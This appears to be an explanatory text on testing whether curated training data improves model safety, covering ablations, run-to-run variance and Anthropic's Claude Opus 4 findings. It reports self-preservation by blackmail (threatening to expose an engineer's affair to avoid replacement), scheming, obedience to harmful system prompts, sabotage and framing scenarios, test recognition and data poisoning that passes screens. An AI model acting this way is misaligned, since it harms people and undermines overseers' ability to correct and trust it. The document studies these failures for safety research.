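As with near-duplicate test questions, there is less evidence than the totals suggest. Another model graded everything three times, so the 663 judgements cover only 221 harmful requests and the 348 cover only 116 harmless ones. One failure in 663 independent trials would suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.8%, but one in 221 suggests at most about 2.5%. The true refusal rate for harmless requests could be from about 3% to 13%, so the model may have exceeded the five-point limit by chance.

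### Removing part of the data and retraining

These tests can show that a new model is better than the old one, but not which change to the data made it better. To find out, a developer can run an ablation, which means retraining the model without one part of the data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. The part might be a source, a category of harm or a batch of relabelled examples. Removing it also makes the training set smaller, so a careful developer fills the gap with ordinary examples.

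One can also test curation by changing the weight of part of the data. In the tests of GOAL, unsafe answers rose steeply when the weight of harmful examples was halved, which shows how much the model's safety depended on them.

Training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can get different scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of 3 points is weak evidence that curation helped. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to about 1.3 points. Retraining a large model this often is expensive, so a developer may have to repeat only the fine-tuning or use a smaller model, and the result may not hold when the large model is fully retrained.

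Ablations can also fail to show the value of overlapping data. If two datasets teach a model the same thing, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both would make the model worse.

Anthropic once accidentally left out a safety dataset. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes early versions that obeyed harmful system prompts (standing instructions a developer places at the start of a conversation). When a system prompt gave them the role of shopping assistant for the dark web, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identity data in a simulation. When another told them to help sell sham medical products through an advice app, they complied in almost every case.

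While investigating, Anthropic found that it had omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training. The final model rarely obeyed such prompts, but because Anthropic made the changes together, one can't tell from this case how much of the problem the missing dataset would have prevented.

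Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found so much scheming in the faulty early version that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributes the scheming largely, but not entirely, to the same obedience to system prompts. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model and relied on similar scenarios of its own.

Anthropic found the omission because testers saw the model misbehave and looked for the cause. Reading the training examples couldn't have revealed it, since every example present could have been flawless. Comparing the datasets in the training run with the planned list might have caught it much earlier.

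### Training on cases like the test

Claude Opus 4 also did badly in tests that gave it a reason to misbehave. In one fictional scenario, the model read in emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when, according to the emails, its replacement shared its values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to train such behaviour out of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Data amounts are in tokens.

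| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also tends to reason about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

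The last two datasets did equally well on these scenarios, but their results differed in separate automated audits. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies of a test risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

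They add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

An ablation showed that the advice data reduced misbehaviour mainly because its answers had been rewritten. A Claude model had written each answer and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no advice data. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only from about 1% to 2%, a difference that could be chance.

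Narrow learning is also a problem in work on Claude's character. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

But improvements on a benchmark can carry over to other settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged narrow fixes. In both studies, the researchers used tests that had played no part in the training to find out whether an improvement was real.

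Such tests also have limits. Kutasov and colleagues note that a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 applies only to their current tests and that the model might still take harmful actions in untested situations. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A classifier found signs of such recognition in 5 of 414 audit transcripts for Claude Opus 4 and in 18 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic didn't yet have the data to tell how much the models' behaviour differed outside simulations.

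### Why screening the examples isn't enough

Checking every example for bad behaviour before training does not replace this testing. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the assistant resisted temptation in every example of two 30-million-token datasets, so a reviewer making only that check would have passed both. Yet training on one left the rate of misbehaviour at 15%, while training on the other cut it to 3%.

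Training examples can also do harm when they lack context or appear in large numbers. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's experiments. The model had learned about Jones Foods from about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment in its pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the system prompts that explained the fiction, and the model learned to invent the missing instructions. Anthropic thinks that the number of transcripts and their distinctive format contributed, and neither would stand out to someone reviewing one transcript at a time. Because of the mistake, Anthropic could also no longer rely on tests based on that experiment for this model.

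Deliberately harmful data can be even harder to spot. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it.

Screening examples is still worthwhile because it removes blatant errors before they can harm the model. But it cannot replace testing the trained model, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the data and on the model being trained.
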